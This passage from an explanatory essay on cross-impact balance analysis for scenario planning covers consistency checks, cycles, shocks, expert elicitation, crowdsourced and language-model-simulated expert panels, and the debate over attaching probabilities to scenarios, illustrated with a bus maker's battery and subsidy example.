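If several states tie, the program needs a rule, such as leaving the factor unchanged. The number of scenarios is finite, so the sequence must eventually repeat. It ends either in a *fixed point*, which is a scenario that is its own successor, or in a *cycle* of two or more scenarios. The fixed points are the consistent scenarios.

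One starting scenario has flat prices, a dense network and no subsidy. The dense network adds 2 to the sum for falling prices and the missing subsidy subtracts 1, so that sum is +1. The sum for a dense network is −2 − 1 = −3, and the sum for "subsidy on" is +1. All three factors therefore change, giving falling prices, a sparse network and a subsidy. In this new scenario the sums are −1 for falling prices, +3 for a dense network and −1 for the subsidy, so all three factors change back. The sequence alternates between these two scenarios forever. Half of the eight starting scenarios end in this cycle, and a quarter end at each fixed point.

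This cycle arises because the calculation updates the factors simultaneously. The price responds to the network's last state and the network to the price's last state, so they keep swapping. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, instead updates one factor per step, starting with the one whose state falls furthest short of its best alternative. In the scenario with flat prices, a dense network and no subsidy, the network falls short by 6 points and the other two factors by 2 each. The network becomes sparse, the subsidy returns, and succession stops at the consistent scenario with flat prices. Under this rule, all eight starting points lead to a fixed point. The list of consistent scenarios is the same under both rules, since no factor in them has a better-supported state to move to.

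Other cycles persist under any updating rule. If the planners decide that the subsidy matters more for battery prices than they thought, and raise that one effect from 1 to 3, no scenario is consistent. One-at-a-time updating then cycles through six scenarios without ever settling: the price stalls after the subsidy ends, the network thins out, the subsidy returns, the price falls, the network grows again, and the government ends the subsidy once more. This sequence is a believable history of an industry.

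A methods sheet by the German research institute ITAS compares consistent scenarios to a Nash equilibrium, where no player in a game can do better by changing only their own move. The comparison fits because a game may also have several equilibria, and they need not be good for anybody. Some games have none unless players randomise their moves, for instance when one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching it. The battery price and the strong subsidy have that relationship.

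### What a zero means

Impact sums are compared only within one factor, so adding the same number to a row's scores for all states of that factor does not affect the comparison. If the planners had scored a falling price +4 for a dense network and 0 for a sparse one, the dense network would still be ahead by 4. Many teams balance each row anyway, so that anything that promotes one state restricts another. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes this rule for a model of world crises with 45 states across 11 factors, which requires more than 1,800 scores. One factor, global governance, has four states, ranging from minimal engagement to what the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls "thick global governance".

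In this model, a zero can mean that one state has little or no influence on another, that its promoting and restricting effects roughly cancel, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. The program treats all three as no influence, which can matter a lot.

In the bus example, the planners might be sure that falling prices lead to a dense network but unsure what flat prices do, and so enter zeros for flat prices. The scenario with flat prices, a sparse network and a subsidy then becomes inconsistent, because the subsidy alone now pushes the network towards dense. Only the favourable scenario remains. The unfavourable one disappears because of the zeros, although nobody judged it impossible or even unlikely. Balancing the rows does not prevent this, since a row of zeros is balanced. Weimer-Jehle discusses the general problem under monotonous portfolios (a portfolio is the set of consistent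 scenarios), and gives unbalanced groups of scores and unbalanced columns as causes.

### Testing the IPCC's emissions scenarios

CIB can also test scenarios written by others. The best-known test examined the 40 scenarios in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Climate modellers relied on these scenarios for about a decade. They are based on four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. A2, for example, is a world of self-reliant regions with a steadily growing population. A1 divides into three groups by energy supply: fossil-intensive (A1FI), non-fossil (A1T) and a balance of sources (A1B). The IPCC called the scenarios "equally valid" and gave them no probabilities.

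Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to check whether such storylines are internally consistent. They broke each storyline down into judgements about pairs of factors, then calculated what those judgements imply for the whole storyline. The work began as a doctoral thesis, whose results Schweizer (2010) summarises in *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*.

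The scenarios differed in consistency. Some described self-reinforcing trends that could last, while others described unstable, transitional situations. Schweizer concludes that the scenarios are not equally plausible as descriptions of the long term. The other two findings are about what the set left out.

Very carbon-intensive futures, possibly with higher emissions than any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and remained so when the judgements changed. The A1T scenarios, which rely on non-fossil energy, became much more consistent when the judgements gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system. But the IPCC had deliberately excluded new climate policies from all 40 scenarios. The consistency of the A1T scenarios therefore depended on a factor missing from the storylines, which is probably why Schweizer recommends making energy and emissions policy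 explicit factors.

The high-carbon result matters more to anyone planning for a warmer climate, because a scenario set should not omit a self-sustaining future. But it still depends on the experts' scores in the matrix. Changing some of the scores shows that the result does not depend on a few mistaken judgements, but if the experts of the time shared a wrong idea about the cost of solar power, every version of the matrix would contain it. Schweizer notes that the finding anticipated reports of global emissions tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, but a few years of high emissions are weak support for a scenario that runs to the end of the century.

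Whether an inconsistent scenario is less plausible also depends on the time horizon. Over a hundred years, an unstable combination has time to give way to a stable one. But a ten-year roadmap might lie entirely inside the transition, and the consistent scenarios would then describe the world after the roadmap ends. Song, Zhang and Lu, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, have since applied the same kind of test to carbon neutrality scenarios, which typically look a few decades ahead and so fall between these cases.

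### Three scenarios out of 324

An example in the 2006 article that introduced CIB has four factors with three states and one with four, which makes 324 scenarios. Salo and colleagues point out that only three of them are consistent. They note that scenario projects usually write up between four and eight scenarios, so three is not unreasonably few. But they object that the number results from how strict the consistency rule is, and that CIB has no formal measure of how much of the range of possible futures the three scenarios cover.

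Salo and colleagues then construct matrices with no consistent scenario. One has two factors with three states each, and all nine scenarios fail. Because that matrix may look deliberately erratic, they add a second example with three factors whose scores rise or fall steadily from the lowest state to the highest, as an expert's might. All 27 scenarios fail. One fails because the third factor is in a state with an impact sum of −4, while another of its states has +2. They grant that contradictory judgements may be the cause, but they see no structured guidance in the method to help experts avoid them.

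A matrix can have no consistent scenario even when its judgements don't contradict each other. This happens in the bus maker's matrix with the strong subsidy, where the scores are sound but describe two factors that push each other in opposite directions. An analyst who finds no consistent scenario has to check whether the cycles are plausible, as they are here, or result from a row that somebody filled in backwards.

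CIB's defenders have several answers to the criticism that too few scenarios pass. The rule does not have to be a strict yes or no, because Weimer-Jehle also gives each scenario an inconsistency score and treats inconsistencies below a threshold as insignificant. In the eight-scenario example, a threshold of 2 points would raise the number that pass from two to four by admitting both scenarios that fail only because of the subsidy. Weimer-Jehle's book also includes remedies for having too few scenarios or missing an important future, such as expanding the set and tracing the cause of the gap.

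Researchers can also rank combinations by consistency instead of only testing them against a threshold. For a later generation of climate scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, researchers surveyed 25 experts to choose 13 factors and used 19 expert elicitations to fill in the matrix. They then ranked about 1.5 million combinations and worked with the 1,000 most consistent.

Defenders also argue that a group writing scenarios by discussion considers only a handful of combinations, while the CIB program checks all of them. In the few cases where people have used both methods on the same subject, CIB regularly produced futures that the discussion had missed, as it did with the IPCC's set. Most of these reports come from people who use CIB, and disappointing trials are less likely to be published. But the program's coverage of all the combinations does not depend on those reports.

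Excluding a scenario can also be useful. If participants want a future that turns out to be inconsistent, the failing sums show what prevents it. The bus maker's favourite scenario fails because the government stops paying when prices fall, so the company might press for a subsidy with a fixed end date.

None of these replies answers Salo and colleagues' objection about risk, which is that a short list leaves out the harm in all the other scenarios. For example, a company that builds chargers loses money if the network becomes dense while battery prices stay flat, because few people buy electric vehicles. That combination does not appear in any consistent scenario or in the longer list with a threshold of 2.

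How much that matters depends on how often the world is in an inconsistent state, which CIB does not estimate. As an experiment, we can convert the scores into chances. Each point of support doubles a state's weight, so sums of +1 and −1 give odds of 4 to 1, and sums of +3 and −3 give 64 to 1. At each step, we pick one factor at random and draw its new state with those odds. In the long run, the three factors spend their time as follows.

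| Scenarios | Share of time |
|---|---|
| The two consistent scenarios | 57% |
| The two that fail only because of the subsidy | 30% |
| The four in which price and network do not match | 13% |

The combination that ruins the charging company makes up half of the 13 per cent, so it occurs about 7 per cent of the time. The conversion from scores to odds is invented, and a gentler one would give a higher figure. Any conversion that leaves some room for chance gives a figure above zero, whereas adding up the harm over the consistent scenarios gives exactly zero.

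Salo and colleagues concede that CIB does not automatically make a system look too safe, because analysts can add dangerous scenarios. They object that there is no theory for deciding when analysts have added enough, but accept that this may matter little when the stakes are low or when the aim is for an organisation to learn. Defenders of CIB mostly present it as a way to build internally consistent stories. Ross, who extends the method, states that it provides neither scenario probabilities nor conservative bounds on risk, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point. The charging company could use CIB to identify stable scenarios, but would need another method to decide how much insurance to buy. There is a wider dispute about whether planners should attach probabilities to scenarios at all.

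### Several periods, with shocks

A consistent scenario does not include a date or a path leading to it. Planners can add a path by dividing the future into periods and using the scenario at the end of each period as the start of the next. Without any disturbance, the path soon reaches a fixed point or a cycle and stays there, so planners need to add shocks to produce more interesting paths.

The bus maker's world might be stuck with flat prices, a sparse network and a subsidy. Then a new cell factory opens and, for one period, adds 2 points of support to falling prices and takes 2 from flat ones. The impact sum for falling prices rises from −1 to +1, and prices fall. The network becomes dense and the subsidy ends. In the next period the extra support is gone, but prices keep falling because the dense network now supports them, so the temporary shock has changed the system permanently. A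 shock of 1 point would have produced a tie and changed nothing.

Ross illustrates this idea with a model of decarbonisation that has 15 factors with three states each, which gives about 14.3 million possible scenarios. The factors cover policy, technology, infrastructure and demand, and the scores come from an AI-simulated panel of experts. The paths cover six periods, from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, and begin with every factor in its middle state. Within a period, the program updates one factor at a time and stops after seven updates, whether or not the scenario is consistent by then.

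Shocks enter at two points. A *structural* shock adds random amounts to the scores in the matrix, so it changes how the factors influence one another. A *dynamic* shock adds random amounts to the impact sums and leaves the matrix alone. Part of each dynamic shock carries over to the next period:

shock now = ρ × previous shock + new random amount

About two thirds of a shock remains after five years if ρ is 0.65, and a fifth remains if ρ is 0.20. Ross uses both values, in different runs.

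There are four types of run, with 500 paths for each (and for each of the three matrices in the second type).

| Type of run | What changes | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | Nothing besides the shocks | Structural, with a spread 4.5 times as large in 2030 |
| Different worlds | One of three matrices for the whole path: baseline, faster transition or stress | Structural, of a different strength for each matrix |
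| Uncertain matrix | The program draws every score anew in each period | Structural and dynamic |
| Random disturbance only | Nothing besides the shocks | Structural and dynamic |

For the uncertain matrix, the program draws each score from a normal distribution around the panel's figure. The spread depends on how confident the panel was, and it grows every period until it is six times as large in 2050 as in 2025. The program caps draws at −3 and +3.

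Ross also measures how far a path is from consistency. The *consistency margin* of a factor is the impact sum of its state minus the largest sum among its other states, and the margin of a scenario is the smallest margin of any factor. In the bus example, the scenario with falling prices, a dense network and a subsidy has a margin of −1 − 1 = −2, because the impact sum is −1 for a subsidy and +1 for no subsidy. The *burden* of a path is the total amount by which its margins fall below zero over all periods, so positive margins don't offset negative ones.

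In every type of run, the share of paths on course for net-zero emissions rises sharply in 2030. The one-off shock happens in the same year but does not cause the rise, which also appears in runs without the shock. The panel's matrix has a single dominant fixed point, with net-zero emissions, a strong electricity grid and high investment, and all the paths start from the same place and move towards it. The share of paths with high emissions stays at or near zero except in the runs with an uncertain matrix, where 14 of the 500 paths (2.8 per cent) have high emissions in 2050. Ross classes this outcome as "unexpected", which means only that it occurred in some paths but in fewer than 15 per cent of them.

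In the runs with a one-off shock, an average of 43 per cent of the periods end in an inconsistent scenario, and the average burden is 16.5, or roughly 6 points for each inconsistent period. These figures depend heavily on the limit of seven updates. Ross explains that without it most periods would end at the dominant fixed point, so much of the variety among the paths comes from stopping the calculation early. Such a limit might represent the slowness of real change, but the number seven is just half the number of factors, rounded down, and is not based on data.

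The 2.8 per cent figure is equally sensitive to such choices, since it depends on how fast the spread of the scores grows and how strong the shocks are. Ross calls these settings conventional or illustrative, and there is no full sensitivity analysis. The types of run are also hard to compare because they differ in several respects at once. Each of the three matrices has its own shock strength, for example, so a gap between the "stress" and baseline paths could come from either the matrix or the shocks. Ross therefore treats the differences as qualitative. The exercise is useful in practice because it shows that a future the best-estimate matrix almost rules out becomes possible once the matrix itself is in doubt. A planner can then examine the 14 paths to find which scores produced them.

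Ross writes that such a model, "used honestly", is "structured expert judgement stepped through time", suitable for exploration and stress tests. It has no equations estimated from data and no tested link between its states and real observations. Ross argues that parts of the CIB literature go too far in using such paths to appraise policies, and that this use is inadmissible by the ordinary standards of economics when analysts present the paths as dynamics of real adjustment. The shares of paths are frequencies in a simulation, not probabilities of scenarios. Adding periods or shocks does not remove the underlying limit that the factors come from a list short enough for a workshop to manage.

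The bus maker's matrix determines little about timing. Three paths can start from falling prices, a sparse network and a subsidy. If the factor with the largest shortfall changes first, the network becomes dense and the path ends in the favourable scenario. If the battery price changes first, it becomes flat and the path ends in the unfavourable one. If all the factors change together, the path never ends. The three cases use the same scores and differ only in which factor reacts fastest. The planners may well know which one does, since a government can end a subsidy in one budget while a charging network takes years to build. But a score from −3 to +3 cannot express a duration, so they would have to add that knowledge separately.

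## Who supplies the judgements

The bus maker's matrix lost both of its consistent scenarios when the planners raised a single effect from 1 to 3. Every method described so far depends in this way on the judgements of whoever fills in the table. Analysts obtain these judgements from experts through *elicitation*, which usually takes far longer than the calculation that follows.

### Counting the questions

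In CIB, experts score each direction of influence separately, so 15 factors form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. With three states per factor, each pair has nine combinations of states, and the experts must supply 210 × 9 = 1,890 scores.

In *Eliciting Expert Judgements for Probabilistic Cross-Impact Assessment*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by Salo, Lyly (2020) timed five students on a much smaller task. The first round had 82 questions and took them 83 minutes on average, or about a minute per question. At that pace, one expert would need the following times for a full CIB matrix.

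| Factors and states | Ordered pairs | Scores | Hours for one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with two states | 42 | 168 | 3 |
| 11 with three states | 110 | 990 | 17 |
| 15 with three states | 210 | 1,890 | 32 |
| 36 with two states | 1,260 | 5,040 | 84 |

Some of this work is avoidable. Multipliers are the same in both directions, so only half of them need to be estimated, and a team that balances every row of a three-state matrix can work out a third of the scores from the others. But Lyly's students found the questions harder as the session went on and needed breaks. Lyly guessed that a study ten times as large would take each expert eight to ten hours, though at the students' pace, including a short second round, it would take sixteen.

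### Interviews, workshops and Delphi

When the analyst interviews experts one at a time, no expert can dominate the others, and their disagreements remain visible as differences between their matrices. The analyst then has to combine the matrices, and averaging them can hide those disagreements. Among the forty mobile television managers, the only content provider could hardly change the pooled figures.

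A workshop produces one matrix directly. Participants hear one another's reasons and can agree on what a "dense" charging network means before they score it. However, a majority or a forceful individual may decide the scores, and the minutes rarely record who disagreed. Ross and Ross (2026) make this criticism in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* and propose replacing the participants with a language model.

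The *Delphi method* is an older answer to the same problem. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who later worked on cross-impact analysis, described it in 1963. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and give their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, the experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds typically take three to four months, and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

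Anonymity keeps loud participants from dominating, but experts are still drawn toward the group's average. In a ransomware study by Barrett and colleagues that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the spread of the human estimates shrank by about a quarter between two rounds. It is impossible to tell from the numbers whether the people who moved had learned something or merely given in. The facilitator also has more influence than in an interview, because he or she chooses the experts, words the questions and decides which arguments go into the summary.

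### What the students got wrong

Lyly's study combined interviews with a Delphi round. The students estimated how the pandemic might delay graduation in 2020–21, using four factors with three states each: the spread of the virus, the share of teaching online, credits earned and personal finances. Each student had a separate remote session. In the second round, Lyly told them roughly how far their answers were from the others' and in which direction, and they revised some of them.

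To test their accuracy, the students first answered eight *seed questions* on quantities and eight on cross-impacts. A seed question is one whose answer is known to the analyst but not to the expert. Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses such questions to give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true values about as often as they should.

The students did better on the quantities, although Lyly had set an easier standard for the cross-impacts, expecting their ranges to contain only 60 per cent of the true values. Had Lyly expected 90 per cent, as with the quantities, only two of the five students would have passed. Lyly's scoring formula implies that the other three each missed at least four of the eight. The sample of five students and eight questions is tiny, and none of the students was an expert in epidemiology or university management. Still, the result is a concern for the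 whole family of methods, because the students had found the cross-impact scores quick and easy to give.

The scale may be part of the problem. Lyly and the Finnish 3D-printing study came from the same research group and both used scores from −3 to +3, but with different multipliers.

| Score | Lyly's wording | Lyly's multiplier | Finnish study's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Slightly increasing | 1.00 to 1.30 | 1.5 |
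| +2 | Increasing | 1.30 to 1.69 | 2 |
| +3 | Strongly increasing | 1.69 to 2.86 | 3 |

The columns differ in every row. An expert who believes that cheap batteries make a diesel ban 1.5 times as likely should enter +2 on one scale and +1 on the other. An expert who sees only the words cannot tell which scale the analyst has in mind.

As in the Finnish workshop, no probability distribution fitted the first answers. Lyly widened the ranges until one did, but some became too wide to be useful. For example, the multiplier between a critical pandemic and a mixture of online and classroom teaching ended up between 0.30 and 1.40, so the pandemic might make mixed teaching much less likely or somewhat more likely.

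### Recruiting a crowd

If experts are scarce and expensive, analysts can look for more of them online. Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) did so for the adoption of renewable energy in *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*. They found 36 factors in the research literature, which form 1,260 ordered pairs, far too many for volunteers to judge. They used statistical results from the same literature to make a first estimate of how strongly the factors affect each other, then kept the seven that seemed most influential or most uncertain.

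They then posted a link to the survey on X. It first checked respondents' expertise, such as years in the field, publications or committee work. It then asked how a given state of one factor would affect a given state of another, on a five-point scale from "strong restrictive impact" (−2) to "strong promoting impact" (+2). In two weeks 31 people qualified, and 14 of them finished. That is a respectable panel size for the field, and recruitment was quick, but the 17 who did not finish may have differed from those who did.

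The matrix used the median of the 14 answers. One eccentric answer has little effect on a median, but if the panel splits evenly between opposite views, the median cancels them out, as averaging probably did in the mobile television study.

Nobody has checked this matrix against one from a conventional panel, and the scenarios cannot replace that check. CIB returned two consistent scenarios, one with all seven factors high and one with all seven low. Thompson and colleagues concede that this may be predictable. One would expect factors such as awareness, ease of use and social influence to support each other. If every high state favours the other high states and every low state the other low ones, both scenarios are consistent however strong or weak the effects are, so a crowd that got every sign right but every strength wrong would also have produced them. Thompson's doctoral thesis, *A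 methodology for consistent scenario construction* (2026), applies the same steps to AI in higher education.

### Five experts from one model

Ross and Ross used a single language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, instead of human experts to study which consistent futures are plausible for Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model took the roles of five specialists, one each for policy and regulation, technology and supply, infrastructure and markets, society and behaviour, and the European and global context.

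The simulated workshop has five phases:

1. The model sets out the scope, the time horizon and the rules of discussion.
2. It chooses the factors.
3. It defines the states of each factor.
4. It scores the cross-impacts, with a confidence code from 1 to 5 for each score.
5. It sets the starting scenario for 2025 and any special rules, such as forbidden combinations.

For each item, the model writes a position and a reason for every specialist, then a discussion, then one agreed result. The model is instructed to argue critically, avoid converging too quickly and note any dissent. Because it can handle only a limited amount of text at once, it works through the matrix in batches, with reminders of the context in between.

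The result was 15 factors with three states each, giving a matrix of 1,890 scores, each with a confidence code. The model scored poor progress on emissions as tightening climate policy more than good progress relaxes it. It also added a rule that fast permits help the electricity grid more when public acceptance is high, which a matrix of pairwise scores cannot represent.

The program then simulated 10,000 paths in five-year steps. For each path it drew the scores at random around the agreed figures, with a spread of 0.2 for the highest confidence code and 1.5 for the lowest. The spread grew by half between 2025 and 2050. If the draws follow a normal distribution, a score of +2 with the lowest confidence would be negative about 9 per cent of the time in 2025 and 19 per cent in 2050. With the highest confidence, this would almost never happen. The program also added random shocks to both the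 scores and the impact sums.

The share of paths in the state "net-zero aligned" grows over time because the scores increasingly favour it as policy, renewables and the grid develop. With 10,000 paths, chance shifts this share by only about half a percentage point. But all the paths derive from one matrix, which one model produced in one workshop. The same model also set the size of the shocks meant to test that matrix.

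In the next stage, the same model played ten stakeholders, such as industry, consumers and labour unions, who picked one of four candidate paths. Their instructions favoured paths that reach net zero by 2050, so their choice of such a path is not a forecast. In the chosen path, climate policy tightens only in 2045, because of a random draw. Three more simulated experts then turned the path into figures for energy models, including a carbon price.

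Ross and Ross checked how errors in the scores affect the results, and they published the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. They call this a "Glass Box" standard of validation. It lets a reader find the argument behind any score, which few human workshops allow. But a well-argued score can still be wrong, and they report no comparison with a human panel. Ross's related study of shocks, whose scores also came from a simulated panel, reports none either.

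### How close models come to people

No published study appears to compare a model's cross-impact matrix with one that human experts filled in on the same question. Ross and Ross believe theirs is the first use of a simulated panel in CIB. The nearest evidence concerns probabilities and ratings of single items.

Lorenz and Fritz reran three human expert studies with panels of five simulated experts, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. In one, by Murray and colleagues, experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of different ability. The estimates of two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8, so both models' estimates were closer to the first panel's than the second panel's were.

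The models did worse on a 2019 study of sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, the human experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution was about 120 millimetres, while both models gave about 65. The study was old enough to have been in the models' training data, which makes the gap more surprising, though the human estimate may be the wrong one.

Lorenz and Fritz could check the two models' estimates of AI systems' success rates in security tests against the actual rates, and the estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The simulated experts' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the test. This is a reason to doubt Ross and Ross's confidence codes, which also rely on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

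Other comparisons suggest that models match experts more closely on the direction and ranking of judgements than on the size of ratings. In *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), Gemini matched the direction of past expert consensus on 84 per cent of 32 items, and that of a new panel of sleep specialists on 95 per cent. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) compared how models and crop scientists rated different versions of advice to rice growers. The two groups ranked the versions similarly, but the models scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), all five models rated risks lower on average than cybersecurity professionals did.

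Some of these errors would not matter for CIB. If a model exaggerates every score by half, all the impact sums grow by half and the same states still have the highest sums. A tilt towards pleasant outcomes does matter, because it favours one state over another. Suppose each of the 14 scores that bear on "net-zero aligned" is off by about 0.5. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.5 × √14, or about 1.9. If they are all in the same direction, the sum is off by about 7. Ross and Ross draw each score separately around its agreed value, which allows for independent errors but not for errors that share a direction.

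### One opinion counted five times

The strongest argument for simulated panels is that a human panel is often impossible to arrange. A small organisation that would never get 32 hours from each of five specialists can have a full matrix in days. Ross and Ross think this would especially help poorer regions, where few institutions can afford scenario studies. That is probably too hopeful, since a model presumably has less to draw on for places that few people have written about.

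The other advantage of simulated experts is that a question can be rerun without reconvening a panel. In the ransomware study, the question sheet gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. Lorenz and Fritz found this by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median. Analysts could also use a model to find ambiguous questions before any expert sees them.

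Against this stands the doubt whether five simulated experts are five experts. If n experts make errors of similar size and the correlation between any two of them is r, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With an invented correlation of 0.8, five experts are worth 1.19 and fifty are worth 1.24. That bears on studies such as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which one small OpenAI model played fifty experts in forty roles.

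Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the roles affect the answers. In the first round, answers from different roles on the same model were 2.4 points apart, and answers from the same role on different models were 4.8 points apart. After the experts had seen a summary of the panel's views, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5, while the gap between models was still 4.4. The final agreement among the roles is therefore a poor measure of how certain the answer is. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the differences between models.

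The roles in Lorenz and Fritz's study converged almost completely after one summary, without pressure from any strong personality. This also casts doubt on the claim in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) that the bandwagon effect is negligible among simulated experts because they don't differ in strength of personality. Bertolotti and Mari ran a Delphi on the future of generative AI with simulated experts only, using the small model GPT-4o mini. Each expert had a randomly drawn nationality, education and field. An organising agent, running on the same model, turned the answers into new questions for five rounds, whether or not the panel agreed.

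Bertolotti and Mari made twelve runs, three for each combination of 5 or 15 experts and 5 or 15 questions. Geopolitics and international collaboration came up in all twelve and economic disparities in eleven, but education came up in only six and privacy in two. A single run would therefore have been a poor guide to the themes the model can produce. A theme's recurrence in every run shows that the model reliably writes about it in connection with generative AI, but does not establish that it will shape the technology's future. The study also had no human panel for comparison.

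Defenders of simulated panels can fairly reply that human experts share errors too, since they read the same journals and go to the same conferences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that groups of human experts disagree so much that the human baseline is itself uncertain. Its participants were divided between concern about the lack of validation and a strong wish to test the idea. Using a different model for each simulated expert, which Ross and Ross mention but did not try, should help, though perhaps less than hoped. All five models in the risk-assessment study erred in the same direction relative to the professionals, and both of Lorenz and Fritz's models gave half the human figure for sea level.

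People and models could also divide the 1,890 scores. A simulated panel would fill in the whole matrix, and a program would then change the scores one at a time to find those that alter the list of consistent scenarios. Human experts would score these themselves, along with a random sample of the rest to check whether the panel's scores are biased overall. A hundred sampled scores would take an expert less than two hours. In the bus maker's matrix, the experts would first judge how strongly the subsidy affects battery prices.

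## Should scenarios carry probabilities?

Experts, crowds and language models can all fill a cross-impact matrix with numbers, but many scenario planners still refuse to assign probabilities to the resulting scenarios. They want a scenario to be plausible and think asking for its probability does harm. Others reply that a company cannot decide what to spend on a scenario without some idea of how likely it is. The dispute dates from the 1970s and has continued partly because people use a few words loosely.

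### Possible, plausible, consistent, probable

A future is *possible* if nothing we know rules it out, and *plausible* if someone can also explain how it might come about. It is *consistent* if its parts can exist together, and *probable* if it is likely to happen. For example, it is possible that every bus in a city will break down on the same morning, but it is not plausible without a common cause.

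Now suppose that in 2031, just as the diesel ban takes effect, a fire closes the only plant that makes the bus maker's battery cells. This scenario is plausible, because factories do burn down, and consistent, because a fire doesn't conflict with a ban. But if such a fire hits one plant in 200 each year, and the planners give the ban a 0.10 chance of starting in 2031, the probability of both is 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

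Seeve and Vilkkumaa rate scenarios by consistency because they want to prepare organisations for a range of plausible futures, some of them improbable. A list of the most likely scenarios would leave out the fire, even though the bus maker might well want a second supplier in case it happened.

Workshop participants may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which participants gave extreme values for groups of driving forces, as they would in an intuitive-logics exercise. Depending on the condition, they were asked to think of "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" outcomes. The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood the two words in much the same way.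 "Surprising" produced more extreme values. Planners who ask for plausible outcomes may therefore be getting probable ones, without learning how probable they are.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because each detail multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Thinking otherwise is the *conjunction fallacy*. The 1982 forecasters committed it as a group when they rated a diplomatic break as more probable with an invasion of Poland added to the scenario. In a longer version of the bus maker's story, with invented numbers, the probability falls at every step.

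| The story so far | Probability |
|---|---|
| A diesel ban is in force by 2032 | 0.50 |
| … and batteries are cheap | 0.42 |
| … and the depots get their grid connections on time | 0.32 |
| … and a court ruling on air quality has forced the cities' hand | 0.19 |
| … and the bus maker's main rival is late with its own model | 0.09 |

Adding details to a scenario can make it more persuasive even as it becomes less probable, because some details give reasons for others. Cheap batteries raise the probability of a diesel ban from 0.50 to 0.70, so "batteries became cheap, and the cities banned diesel" sounds more plausible than a ban with no explanation. A listener who judges the story by how well the ending follows from the beginning will arrive at something like 0.70. The probability of the whole story is only 0.42, because batteries have a 0.60 chance of becoming cheap in the first place. Even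 nearly certain details lower the probability when there are many of them. A story with ten details, each with a probability of 0.9 given those before it, has a probability of about 0.35.

The commentary *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting* warns that a story's plausibility is likely to make people over-confident in its key features. It cites an experiment in which reading optimistic or pessimistic stories biased people's subsequent forecasts.

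A scenario writer can reasonably answer that nobody expects a story to come true in every detail, because it stands for a family of similar futures. Roponen and Salo's definition makes this idea exact. The probability of a partial scenario, which fixes only some factors, is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete scenarios that share those states. "Cheap batteries and a ban" therefore has a probability of 0.42 however many stories people write about it. If probabilities are used at all, they should be attached to partial scenarios rather than to detailed stories.

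### The case from Shell and Global Business Network

Wack's refusal to use probabilities spread with the people who learned the method. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric had given its scenarios rough probabilities, but he stopped assigning them after he joined the consultancy SRI International. Peter Schwartz learned scenario planning at SRI and Shell, and co-founded Global Business Network (GBN) in 1988. Millett, who disagrees with them, lists their reasons and quotes a Shell veteran's recollection that Wack called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

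The main argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that numbers turn them back into forecasts. *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* (Derbyshire, 2017) reports that Shell left probabilities out in the 1970s because participants concentrated on the numbers and lost interest in futures that looked unlikely but could do great damage. The mobile television study, for example, ranked its scenarios by probability and drew its strategic conclusions from the first one, which had a probability of 0.040. But managers also pick favourites when there are no numbers. In Millett's experience, they choose the "most interesting" scenario, which tends to match the company's culture and wishes. Both sides are reporting what they saw in their own projects. Still, because the television study gave the probability, readers could see how low it was and object to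 the choice of scenario.

The second reason for leaving probabilities out is that a company should treat all its scenarios as equally likely and plan for each, but "equally likely" is itself a statement about probability. Four equally likely scenarios get 0.25 each. If the writers split the boom scenario into two versions, each of the five scenarios gets 0.20, and the probability of a boom rises from 0.25 to 0.40 although nothing in the world has changed. Shell did not follow the rule. In 1972 Wack's team told managers that one of the comfortable scenarios needed three very unlikely things to happen at once, which is a judgement of likelihood in words.

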